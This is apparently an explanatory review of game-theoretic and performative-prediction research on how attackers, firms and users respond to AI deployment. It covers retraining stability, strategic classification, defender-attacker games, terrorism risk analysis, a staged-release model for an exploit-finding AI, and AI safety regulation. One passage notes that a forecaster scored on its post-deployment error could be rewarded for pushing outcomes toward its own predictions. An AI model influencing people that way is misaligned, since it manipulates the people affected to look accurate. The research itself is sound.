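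This is a good argument against prediction from historical data alone. It is weaker against game theory, which ends the chain by looking for an equilibrium. But a game can have several equilibria, and the modeller may not know which one people will reach. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI systems against opponents and partners that adapt during the test, and note that most test attacks are still single attempts or fixed batches.

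### Deployments too small to provoke a response

Many AI systems are probably too limited for any of this to matter. A program that schedules maintenance in one factory, for example, gives outsiders little reason to change their behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues expect methods that ignore such responses to keep working in narrow domains, and accept that the gap may stay small for less capable systems.

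Players' responses can also leave the best decision unchanged. In the release example, full release remains worthwhile until the chance of a hostile environment passes 14.3%. If responders raise that chance from 10% to 12%, the value of releasing falls from 3 to 1.6, but the developer should still release. A chance move with slightly wrong odds is good enough here, and it is much easier to work with than a model of everyone who might respond.

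However, a developer can't always judge how the environment will respond from the size of its own deployment. Suppose 100 developers each release the same underlying model to a different 1% of users, and all face the same environment. By the earlier formula, each release raises the chance of a hostile environment by only 0.2 percentage points, and each developer's pilot suggests that releasing is worthwhile. Together, the releases raise the chance to 30%, and each developer expects a loss. If developers then withdrew one at a time until nobody expected a loss, 21 would remain, and their combined gain would be close to zero. A single developer controlling all the releases would stop at 11% of users.

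## When the odds are learned from data the system has changed

A developer whose release changes the odds could keep its simple model and update the odds after each release. It would measure how often the environment is hostile, use that frequency as the probability in the chance move, and choose again. Companies often do something similar when they retrain prediction systems on recent data.

In the pilot example, the chance of a hostile environment was 0.1 + 0.2s, where s is the share of users who have the system. The pilot's estimate of about 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.143, so the developer releases to everyone. It then measures 0.3 and withdraws the system. The chance falls back to 0.1, so it releases again. Each estimate is accurate for the release that produced it, but the developer alternates forever between releasing, which loses 11, and withdrawing, which earns nothing.

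Smaller steps would stop the switching. If the developer adds a few users whenever the latest odds make another user worthwhile, and removes a few whenever they don't, it settles at 21% of users, where the odds reach the threshold and the release is worth nothing. The best choice is still 11% of users, which is worth 0.16. The developer misses it because it ignores how its next step will change the odds.

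### Stable and optimal points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

A chance move has one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after the developer deploys a model with settings θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on a piece of data z, the developer's expected loss is

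PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

The settings appear twice because they determine both how well the model handles the data and what the data will be. Retraining accounts only for the first effect. It holds fixed the data that the current model produced and finds the settings with the lowest loss on them.

A model is at a stable point if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. It is at an optimal point if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it produces. A model can be at either point without being at the other.

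Suppose a developer runs a service at scale θ, with running costs of θ²/2 and a benefit of z per unit of scale. The loss is costs minus benefits, or θ²/2 - θz. The service becomes more useful as it grows, so z averages 1 + 0.25θ. A developer who thinks z has a fixed average m minimizes the expected loss under that belief by choosing θ = m.

Starting from zero, this developer estimates an average benefit of 1 and chooses a scale of 1. At that scale it measures 1.25, so it moves to 1.25, then to 1.3125, and so on. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance, and the developer settles at 4/3. But its true expected loss is

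θ²/2 - θ(1 + 0.25θ) = 0.25θ² - θ

which is lowest at θ = 2. The developer gains 1 there, compared with 0.89 at 4/3. It stops too early because it ignores the extra usefulness that further growth would bring.

At the optimal point, a forecast can also be further from the event's actual probability than at the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a forecast that pushes an outcome in its own direction. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. At the stable point, the forecast is 75% and the event happens 75% of the time. At the optimal point, the forecast is 83% but the event happens only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because it makes the event more certain and therefore easier to predict. A developer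 who scores a system only on its errors after deployment could reward it for influencing people.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the distribution of the data can move when the settings change by one unit. This is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the settings change. Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change with the settings or the data.

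The proof bounds the effect of one round. If two models differ by x, their data differ by at most εx, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεx. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεx/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this shift is smaller than x, so every round brings the model closer to the stable point.

In the service example, β and γ are both 1, so the response has to be weaker than 1. A response of 0.25 meets this condition. With a response of 1.2, the developer's scale goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keeps growing without limit. This growth benefits the developer in this example because every new unit makes the others more useful. If growth instead attracted attackers and the response were -1.2, the developer would switch forever between scales of 0 and 1. It would lose 0.7 at a scale of 1, whereas it would gain 0.15 at a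 scale of 0.29.

The condition is tight because, for any sensitivity at or above γ/β, retraining never converges in some cases. Strong convexity is also necessary. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which retraining jumps between -1 and 1 however weak the response is.

Retraining can still settle on a poor choice. With a response of 0.6 and a maximum scale of 10, it settles at 2.5 and gains 3.1, while full scale would gain 20. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is how quickly the loss can change with the data. In this example the limit is 12, which is larger than the whole range of choices.

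These results cover simple statistical models better than modern AI. The loss functions used to train neural networks are generally not convex, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a language model will settle. The theorem also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. An attacker who learned something from the first deployment would break that assumption.

### Applicants who adapt to a credit score

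In strategic classification, an institution sorts applicants with a rule, and the applicants change their details to get a better result. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other sees the commitment and replies. Perdomo and colleagues show that the institution's best commitment, which takes the replies into account, is the optimal point. Retraining at best finds the stable point, where the rule fits the applicants as they are now.

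One simulation modeled a bank that predicts defaults, using records of 18,357 people with 10 features each. Applicants could change three of the features: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. They shifted each of these by ε times the weight the bank gave it, so a larger ε meant that changes were easier to make. The changes never affected whether someone would repay.

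Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. From the settings that Perdomo and colleagues report, the theorem required ε to be below about 0.02, and only one of the values they tried, 0.01, met that condition. They also tested a method that adjusts the model by one small step per round. It settled for small values of ε even though none of the values they tried met its stricter condition. Retraining can therefore settle even when the theorem's condition isn't met.

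The records came from real people, but a formula generated the responses, so the simulation provides no evidence of how strongly applicants respond in practice. A bank that knew the formula could do better than retrain. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it can work through the responses before deploying anything.

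Without that knowledge, the optimal point is much harder to find. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces. To check whether it is optimal, the developer has to compare it with every other model, each evaluated on the data it would produce.

### How a false belief can look confirmed

The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2016) studied players who fit a wrong model to data that their own actions help produce. They named their solution Berk-Nash equilibrium, partly after the statistician Robert Berk. He showed in 1966 that someone who uses Bayes' rule, but considers only wrong hypotheses, ends up believing the ones that fit the data best. A Berk-Nash equilibrium has two conditions:

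1. Each player's strategy is the best one given what that player believes.
2. Each player believes only in the versions of their model that come closest to the data which everyone's strategies produce.

"Closest" refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the data that actually occur, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the probability under the player's model. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. If every player's model can represent the truth and the data are enough to identify it, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

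In the service example, the developer wrongly assumes that the average benefit doesn't depend on scale. At a scale of 4/3 it measures an average benefit of 4/3, so the best-fitting version of its model sets the benefit at 4/3. Given this belief, its best scale is 4/3. Both conditions hold, and the developer has no reason to doubt its model, because the model's prediction is exactly right. Collecting more data at the same scale would only make the developer more confident.

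The system's model predicts that a scale of 2 would gain 0.67, when the true gain would be 1. Because 0.67 is less than the 0.89 it gets now, the system has no reason to try that scale and discover the mistake. The developer that settled at 21% of users is in a similar position, since it believes the odds are fixed at 14.3% and measures 14.3%.

A false belief can produce data that seem to confirm it. Suppose a group of borrowers defaults 10% of the time at a normal interest rate and 15% at a high one. A bank wrongly assumes that the group's default rate is fixed, and it charges the high rate if its estimate is above 12%. If it starts with an estimate of 15%, it charges the high rate and sees 15% default. If it starts with 10%, it charges the normal rate and sees 10% default. Two banks could keep these different estimates for the same group for years, each supported by its own records.

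To discover the response, a player has to vary its actions and keep the results. The service developer's first two measurements were 1 at a scale of 0 and 1.25 at a scale of 1, which imply a response of 0.25 if nothing else changed. But a developer who is certain that the environment doesn't respond will attribute the difference to outside events, and may also discard the first measurement as out of date.

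### When the world also changes by itself

Outside events do change the data, of course. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study retraining when the data come partly from people who respond to the model and partly from a source that changes independently of it. In round t the distribution is

Dₜ(θ) = (1 - αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

where Pₜ is the outside source and αₜ is its share of the data. If αₜ is always 0, this is ordinary performative prediction. If αₜ is always 1, the environment doesn't respond at all.

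Retraining converges more easily when some of the data come from an outside source. The condition becomes ε < γ/((1 - α)β), where α is the smallest outside share in any round. Suppose half of the data in the service example come from customers whose average benefit is 1 whatever the developer does, and the other half from customers with the strong response of 1.2. The overall average is then 1 + 0.6θ, and retraining settles at 2.5 instead of diverging as it did before.

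But the stable point now moves whenever the outside source changes. If the outside customers' average benefit rises from 1 to 2, the stable point rises from 2.5 to 3.75. The developer always retrains on the last round's data, so it follows the stable point one step behind.

Lee and Zrnic's main guarantee limits the total cost of being behind. They add up, over all rounds, the loss of the deployed model minus the loss of that round's stable point. They prove that this total is at most

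L/(1 - k) × (initial distance + total movement of the stable point)

where k = (1 - α)εβ/γ, and L is here how quickly the expected loss can change with the settings. If the outside source stops changing, the total stays finite, so the average cost per round falls towards zero. If it keeps jumping by similar amounts, the limit grows with every round and guarantees little.

They tested this with credit records for 30,000 people, again using a formula for the responses. When the outside source jumped at random each round, retraining worked best if that source's share of the data shrank quickly. When the outside source stayed the same, retraining worked best if all the data came from it. Both results match the theory.

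This guarantee compares the developer only with stable points, so a developer could meet it and still miss the entire difference between 4/3 and 2. To approach the optimal points, Lee and Zrnic use a method in which the developer deliberately experiments. In each round, the developer gives slightly different versions of the model to two halves of the population and moves towards whichever does better. If the expected loss PR is convex and the best settings don't change, the limit on the average excess loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The limit also grows with the number of settings, so it is of little use for a language model with billions of them.

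Such an experiment works only if each half responds to its own version. When the company tested careful and assertive self-driving cars, other drivers could not tell which version they were facing, so they responded to the mix of the two.

### Choosing before anyone responds

Retraining and experiments both require the developer to survive its early mistakes. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study a developer who has to choose before seeing any response. The game has three steps:

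1. The developer, or leader, uses past data to choose a rule that predicts an outcome from several pieces of information.
2. A follower sees the rule, or tries it out, and changes some of that information in pursuit of its own goals.
3. The leader applies the rule to the changed data and bears the loss.

The leader knows which pieces of information the follower can change, but perhaps not what the follower wants. It can still limit its loss, because the follower's reply must be one of those possible changes, and the loss can't exceed the largest that any of them would cause. The leader can calculate this maximum without knowing the follower's goals, by treating the follower as a worst-case Nature with a restricted set of moves.

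In Kühne and colleagues' example, an insurer predicts car owners' claims from their cars' safety features and colour. Safety features prevent accidents, while colour is only correlated with them. An owner who installs safety features to get a lower premium also lowers the true risk, whereas choosing a different colour lowers only the insurer's prediction.

Suppose careful drivers have a 10% chance of making a claim and careless drivers 30%, with equal numbers of each. Four fifths of the careful drivers own grey cars, and four fifths of the careless ones own red cars. The chance of a claim is then 14% for grey cars and 26% for red ones. If each claim costs 100, the insurer breaks even by charging grey owners 14 and red owners 26. But if everyone then buys a grey car, the insurer collects 14 from each owner and pays out an average of 20. An insurer that ignored colour and charged everyone 20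 would break even before and after the change.

A rule that uses only the causes of the outcome is safe from this kind of manipulation, but it ignores the outcome's effects, which can also be useful if nobody can tamper with them. For example, a police report may be good evidence that a driver had an accident, even if the driver's own account is not.

Kühne and colleagues therefore recommend the stable blanket. This set contains the causes of the outcome, the direct effects that the follower cannot alter, and the other causes of those effects. It leaves out any direct effect that the follower can alter and everything downstream of it. Given the information in the stable blanket, the chance of each outcome stays the same whatever the follower does.

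A rule based on the stable blanket is provably at least as good for the leader as one based on causes alone, for two common kinds of follower. One wants to make the leader's predictions as bad as possible. The other wants a high or low prediction and weighs it against the cost of making changes. Under stronger assumptions, the stable blanket also has the smallest worst-case loss of any rule.

### Testing the rules

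In simulations, Kühne and colleagues compared rules based on the causes, on the stable blanket and on all the available information. In the simpler of two simulated worlds, the error of each of the first two rules stayed constant however much the follower could change, and the stable blanket rule had the lower error. The rule based on all the information did well when the follower could make only small changes, but its error rose sharply as the changes grew. The ordering was the same in the more complicated world.

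The game was also run on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and sensors along it. The leader had to predict an outcome based on one infrared sensor, using the light's colour settings and the other sensors. The follower could choose among up to 49 ways of interfering with the two sensors at one position, and wanted to make the average prediction as low as possible. It strongly influenced only the rule that used all the sensors. One method looked for inputs whose link to the outcome stayed the same across three sets of training data, and it chose the colour settings and two sensors that the follower couldn't interfere with. No other rule had a lower error than this one once the follower could choose among about five or more ways of interfering.

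American credit scores are a real-world example. Scoring models have traditionally counted accounts on which an applicant is only an authorised user, such as a spouse's credit card. Some companies charge applicants $1,000 to $2,000 to add them to a stranger's well-kept account, which raises their score without changing their ability to repay. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher category.

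FICO, which develops credit scores, announced in 2007 that its next model would exclude these accounts. After warnings that this might break a law protecting married applicants, it gave the accounts less weight instead. Excluding them makes no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy, but it reduces accuracy for people with two or fewer accounts of their own. A safer rule can therefore be less accurate for the people the lender knows least about.

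### When the guarantees fail

The stable blanket may be too cautious if the follower can make a piece of information less reliable but not useless. Suppose the leader must predict a coin toss that a sensor reports, and the follower can make the sensor wrong at most 10% of the time. The stable blanket leaves out the sensor, so the leader always predicts 50% and has an average squared error of 0.25. A rule that uses the sensor has an error of at most 0.09 whatever the follower does. The proof that the stable blanket has the smallest worst-case loss rules out such cases by assuming, in effect, that the follower can make the excluded information useless.

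Relying on the worst-case limit can also make the leader choose the wrong rule when the follower isn't hostile. In one of Kühne and colleagues' examples, a rule that uses all the information has a worst-case error of 4/3, compared with 1 for the stable blanket. But the follower in that example wants a low average prediction, and its best reply to the first rule leaves the leader with an error of only 2/3. Kühne and colleagues also construct a case where a follower with a more unusual goal makes the stable blanket worse than the causes alone, with errors of 0.25 and 0.22 respectively.

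The leader must also know which information causes what, and the tunnel experiment shows that this is easy to get wrong. Kühne and colleagues began with the device's published causal diagram, which was incomplete and implied that only the colour settings were safe to use. The training data did not fit the diagram, probably because something like background light affected all the sensors. Learning from the data worked here, but they acknowledge that a link that held in every training environment may still fail when a follower makes a new kind of change. A follower can also push cases into regions where the leader has little data and the fitted rule is inaccurate.

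Finally, the follower in this game can affect the outcome only by changing the causes listed in the insurer's diagram. An owner can fit safety features, but nobody can change the chance of an accident in a way the diagram leaves out. In the release example, the outcome is whether the environment is hostile, and a larger release may attract attackers whose reasons are not in the developer's data. The developer cannot protect itself from them by choosing the right information, because they also change how that information relates to the outcome.

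## When attackers and firms respond

If attackers or firms are likely to change their behaviour after a release, a modeller can replace Nature's move with a player who chooses the action with the highest payoff. The probability of a hostile environment is then an output of the model rather than an input. This can reverse the best decision, even in a very small game.

### Two routes into a system

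Suppose attackers can reach a company's AI system by two routes, A and B, and the company can guard only one of them at a time. An attack causes a loss of 100 on an unguarded route and 20 on a guarded one. In the past, attackers used route A 80% of the time.

A company that treats these frequencies as the odds of a chance move will guard A, because it expects to lose 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36 per attack, compared with 84 if it guarded B. But an attacker who sees that the company always guards A will take B, and the company will lose 100. If the company then always moves its guard to the route of the latest attack, the attacker can switch routes each time, and the company will lose 100 on every attack.

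The company does better if it chooses a route at random each day. If it guards A with probability g, the average cost of an attack is

on route A: 20g + 100(1 - g) = 100 - 80g

on route B: 100g + 20(1 - g) = 20 + 80g

An attacker who knows g, but not where the guard is today, takes the route with the higher expected loss for the company. Guarding A more often lowers the expected loss from an attack on A and raises it for the other route, so the higher of the two is smallest when they are equal. At g = 1/2, both are 60. This is more than the 36 the company had hoped for, but much less than 100. The game still has a chance move, but now the company sets the odds. Randomising doesn't help if attackers can see where the guard is each day.

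This is a Stackelberg game in which the defender commits first. Defenders already use such models on a large scale to allocate their resources, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026).

### How many attackers can switch

Some attackers don't respond to defences at all. They may have tools that work on only one route, or they may copy a method that worked for somebody else. Let s be the share of attackers who can switch routes, and suppose the rest keep to the old frequencies. A company that always guards A then loses

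36(1 - s) + 100s = 36 + 64s

per attack. Guarding each route half the time costs 60 whatever the attackers do. Always guarding A is therefore better if 36 + 64s is less than 60, which means that s must be below 24/64, or 37.5%.

No plan between these two does better than both. For any g of at least 1/2, the average loss is (1 - s)(84 - 48g) + s(20 + 80g), which changes by 128s - 48 per unit increase in g. If s is below 37.5%, the loss falls as g rises, so the company should set g to 1. If s is above 37.5%, it should set g to 1/2. It should never go below 1/2, because that would increase the losses from both kinds of attacker.

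If 20% of attackers can switch, the company should guard A and will lose 48.8 on average. The chance model also leads the company to guard A, but it predicts the wrong loss. As with the odds in the release example, a company that is unsure of s needs only its average value. The record of past attacks may contain no information about s, since attackers who had no reason to switch would have stayed on their usual route whether or not they could leave it.

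### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued over the same choice after the attacks of September 2001. US national laboratories proposed that the new Department of Homeland Security use probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed to study accidents at nuclear reactors. Analysts using this method draw an event tree, which is a game tree with only chance moves. They multiply the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. Experts estimate the probabilities of the terrorists' choices much as engineers estimate how often a valve fails.

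In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the department's use of this method for bioterrorism, arguing that terrorists choose their attacks based on the defences they face. The committee wanted analysts to work out those choices from a model of the terrorists' decisions instead of asking experts for fixed odds.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural hazards or machinery in this respect. They considered expected damage a useful first indicator of risk.

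Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, disputed this claim with invented examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and a terrorist learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. He chooses the third, so the ranking is wrong because he knows about it. Another terrorist, who has no idea what will work, tries whatever the experts think is most likely to succeed. Any ranking, even a random one, would then turn out to be right.

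The formula also doesn't show that the "probability of success, given an attack" depends partly on how long the attacker is willing to wait. Suppose the chance that an attack would succeed varies from day to day, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. An attacker who waits for a day when the chance is at least 50% will succeed 75% of the time on average, and one who waits for at least 90% will succeed 95% of the time.

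### What the attacker can find out

Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, everyone knows at the start that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for both. If the attacker can't learn anything more, he chooses B, and the defender should concentrate on B.

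Now suppose the attacker can find out whether B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and he uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Concentrating on B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Protecting against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000, so it is now the better plan. Its advantage is much larger if the attacker can research both attacks and prefers A when both would work.

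| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths, defending only B | Expected deaths, defending both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender should put the probability of attack A at 0, 40% or 30% in these three cases, although the defender has the same information about the attacks in all of them. For a defender who doesn't know which case applies, Brown and Cox recommend defending both, the plan with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. This resembles planning for worst-case Nature, except that the attacker's aim is fixed and only his information is uncertain. This caution adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing.

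Brown and Cox also suggest that better-informed attackers may be less dangerous because they give up on attacks that would fail, but in their own example the better-informed attacker succeeds more often. An attacker who can research both options attacks 72% of the time and every attack succeeds, while an attacker who knows nothing always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time.

### Why good records can mislead

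In another of their examples, a defender has data on 1,100 past attacks of type A, of which 46% succeeded, and 1,011 of type B, of which only 11% did. The defender can improve protection against only one type. The attackers know that they have two kinds of team, which complicates the seemingly obvious choice of A.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite teams | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
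| Ordinary teams | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All teams | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of team succeed about twice as often with B. A looks more dangerous only because the elite teams nearly always used it. If the defender protects against A and all the teams move to B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to about 49%. The figure for elite teams using B comes from only 11 attacks, so a real defender should be cautious about it. But the defender in this example doesn't know there are two kinds of team, and more records of the same sort wouldn't reveal it.

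Ezell replied that his article had already identified these limitations and that the critics had only repackaged them. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that he had not refuted any of their examples. They also rejected the idea that intelligence analysts could correct the probabilities by considering what terrorists know. They thought this could be "worse than useless" if the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

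A defender can put a probability on what an attacker will do, as Ezell and colleagues rightly said, and the argument for treating other players as part of Nature depends on this. But the defender needs a different probability for each possible defence. In the two-route example, a company that had asked "how often will they use A if we always guard it?" would not have relied on the 80%. To answer that question, experts have to think through how the attacker would respond, which is most of what the critics wanted.

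Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts predict this kind of event slightly worse than random guessing. If experts are that bad, they will probably also struggle to say what an attacker wants and can find out, which is a weakness in the critics' position too.

### Secrecy and the mix of attackers

A defence can also change who attacks. Companies sometimes keep the workings of a system secret so that attackers will find fewer flaws, and AI companies have used similar arguments for keeping their models secret. Park and Park (2026) examine this argument with a game model in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. In the model, chance determines whether each hacker is good, and reports flaws, or bad, and exploits them. Each hacker then chooses which system to examine. Closed systems are harder to examine than open ones, and a bad hacker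 usually gains more than a good one from finding a flaw first.

Suppose there are two equally skilled hackers, each as likely to be good as bad, and two systems, one open and one closed. Finding a flaw first is worth 10 to a good hacker and 40 to a bad one. Examining the closed system reduces a hacker's payoff by 8, but examining the open one doesn't reduce it. In equilibrium, good hackers always choose the open system, while bad ones choose the closed system 60% of the time. A bad hacker's expected payoff is 26 from either system, because the closed system has less competition, which offsets the reduction of 8.

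As a result, there is a 51% chance that a bad hacker finds the flaw in the closed system first, and no chance that a good one does. For the open system, the chances are 26% and 65%. Secrecy reduces the number of people who look for flaws, but it drives away the good hackers first. A modeller who assumed that both systems attract the same mix of hackers would miss this effect.

Park and Park prove that open systems are also safer in larger versions of the model, as long as there are enough hackers. The proof assumes that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. It can fail if examining them has even a small cost for everyone, although Park and Park still expect open systems to be safer in practice.

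### A laboratory that sets both sides' abilities

In the examples so far, the attackers' abilities were fixed. A company that releases a powerful AI model may change those abilities and the defenders' at the same time. Landolt and colleagues study a laboratory whose new model is good at finding flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair flaws and the people who exploit them. The laboratory moves first and can do one of three things:

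- release the model to everyone immediately
- give it to defenders now and to everyone else after W weeks
- keep it from both sides

A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weeks. Each can attempt one step on one flaw per week. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users gradually install. The attacker has to either find the flaw and develop an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Once ready, the attacker can strike every week, causing damage proportional to the share of users without the patch.

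The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Landolt and colleagues solve this contest for every possible W, working backwards from the last week. They then choose the release policy that maximizes the defender's payoff minus the laboratory's loss from delay.

The game model no longer takes the frequency of attacks as given, but many chance moves remain. The two sides choose what to attempt, and Nature decides whether each attempt to find a flaw or write a patch succeeds. The probability of success is fixed and depends only on the AI model in use. The laboratory's decision determines which odds apply to each side in each week.

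### Where the odds come from

Nobody has measured these weekly probabilities. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts, gave it results from standard tests of AI models, and asked for estimates. For Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor in the study, Claude Mythos Preview, the average estimates were:

| Weekly chance of success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
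| Finding a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Developing an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Writing a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Testing a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. The average time for a whole series of steps is therefore the sum of 1 divided by each probability, plus one week for shipping the patch. For a single flaw, ignoring the route through the patch, this gives:

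| | Defender ships a patch | Attacker is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Releasing the new model to both sides makes both faster but doubles the attacker's lead, from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender 1.5 weeks ahead.

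The full model gives similar results. Landolt and colleagues first compared five AI models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, with the attacker and defender both using the same one. The frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's result hardly changed, from -13.79 to -13.22. One unit of that result is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that no user has patched.

For the release of Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best policy gave defenders a 24-week head start. Compared with immediate release, this improved the defender's payoff by 3.48 and lowered the attack frequency to 0.27. The delay reduced the laboratory's payoff by 0.05 a week, or 1.2 in total, leaving a net gain of about 2.3.

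Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from a gap in ability between the two sides, not from higher ability on both. They attribute this to the defender having more steps to complete. But their estimates suggest the number of steps isn't the whole explanation. If both sides have GPT-4o, their calculation gives 34.7 weeks for the defender and 39.3 for the attacker. The attacker gets ahead only with later models, because the estimated chance of developing an exploit has risen faster than the chances of writing and testing a patch.

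### How far to trust the 24 weeks

To test their conclusion, Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates at random, 150 times for each new model. With one flaw, giving defenders a head start was best in 80% to 95% of the trials. The ideal length of the head start was much less certain. For Mythos Preview, it was typically 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. For an earlier model, o4-mini, it ranged from 8 to 36 weeks in the middle 80% of trials.

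Landolt and colleagues also assumed the cost of delay, because no public data on it exist. They looked for the range of costs in which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum, then picked a value inside it. This choice guaranteed that the best head start in the model would fall between those extremes, although some head start was better than none at all the costs they examined for this release.

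They acknowledge several other simplifications. Each side can see exactly how far the other has got, which helps the defender more than real life would. The attacker cares only about damage and has no costs. The speed at which users install patches is based on a software industry average, so they don't claim the number of weeks is precise.

The model also assumes that early access never leaks to attackers, and it leaves out rival laboratories. If a rival released an equally capable AI model after eight weeks, the remaining 16 weeks would lower the first laboratory's payoff by 0.8 and protect hardly anyone.

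There is some evidence that defenders can use a head start. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and reportedly found and repaired 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This count doesn't measure how many attacks the head start prevented.

### Weak safety rules that backfire

Firms respond to rules much as attackers respond to guards. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a builder, which makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts the model for a field such as medicine. They move in this order:

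1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the builder, the specialist or both.
2. The builder brings the model to some level of safety, or drops out.
3. The specialist raises the level further, or drops out.
4. If neither has dropped out, they sell the product and share the revenue.

In the simplest version, Laufer and colleagues assume that revenue rises with safety. Suppose the builder brings safety to x, the specialist raises it to y, and they split revenue of y equally. Their payoffs are

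builder: 0.5y - x²

specialist: 0.5y - (y - x)²

Without regulation, the specialist always adds 0.25, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its share of the extra revenue. The builder chooses 0.25 for the same reason. The product has a safety level of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to sell only products with a safety level of at least 0.4. This rule lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the builder can now do nothing and let the specialist meet the requirement alone. The specialist earns 0.2 - 0.16 = 0.04 by complying, so it does not drop out. The builder earns 0.2 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it earned before the rule. Without the rule, a builder that did nothing would have earned 0.125, because the product's safety level would have been just 0.25.

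| Minimum safety | Builder's level | Final safety | Builder earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the builder, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A regulator who treated the builder's 0.25 as a fixed feature of the environment would expect the 0.4 rule to have no effect.

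### When a rule backfires

A minimum safety level for the specialist lowers safety overall if it is below the unregulated level and the builder earns more by leaving the specialist to meet it. If the two split the revenue equally, this happens with any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum gives the builder no reason to cut back, and a higher one raises safety. If the builder gets only 20% of the revenue, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.5.

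Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always a minimum just below the unregulated level that backfires if both firms get part of the revenue. This holds even if the firms negotiate their shares after the regulator announces the rule. The effect can be very small, as in their example, where a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49. In a fuller version where the firms invest in performance as well as safety, some minimum still backfires if each firm would invest in both without regulation. Each does so unless spending on one makes the other much more expensive.

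Regulating both firms can work much better. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more. The rule binds the firms to a result they couldn't reach by a simple promise, because once the builder had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.31 by stopping at 0.75 and only 0.25 by going on to 1.

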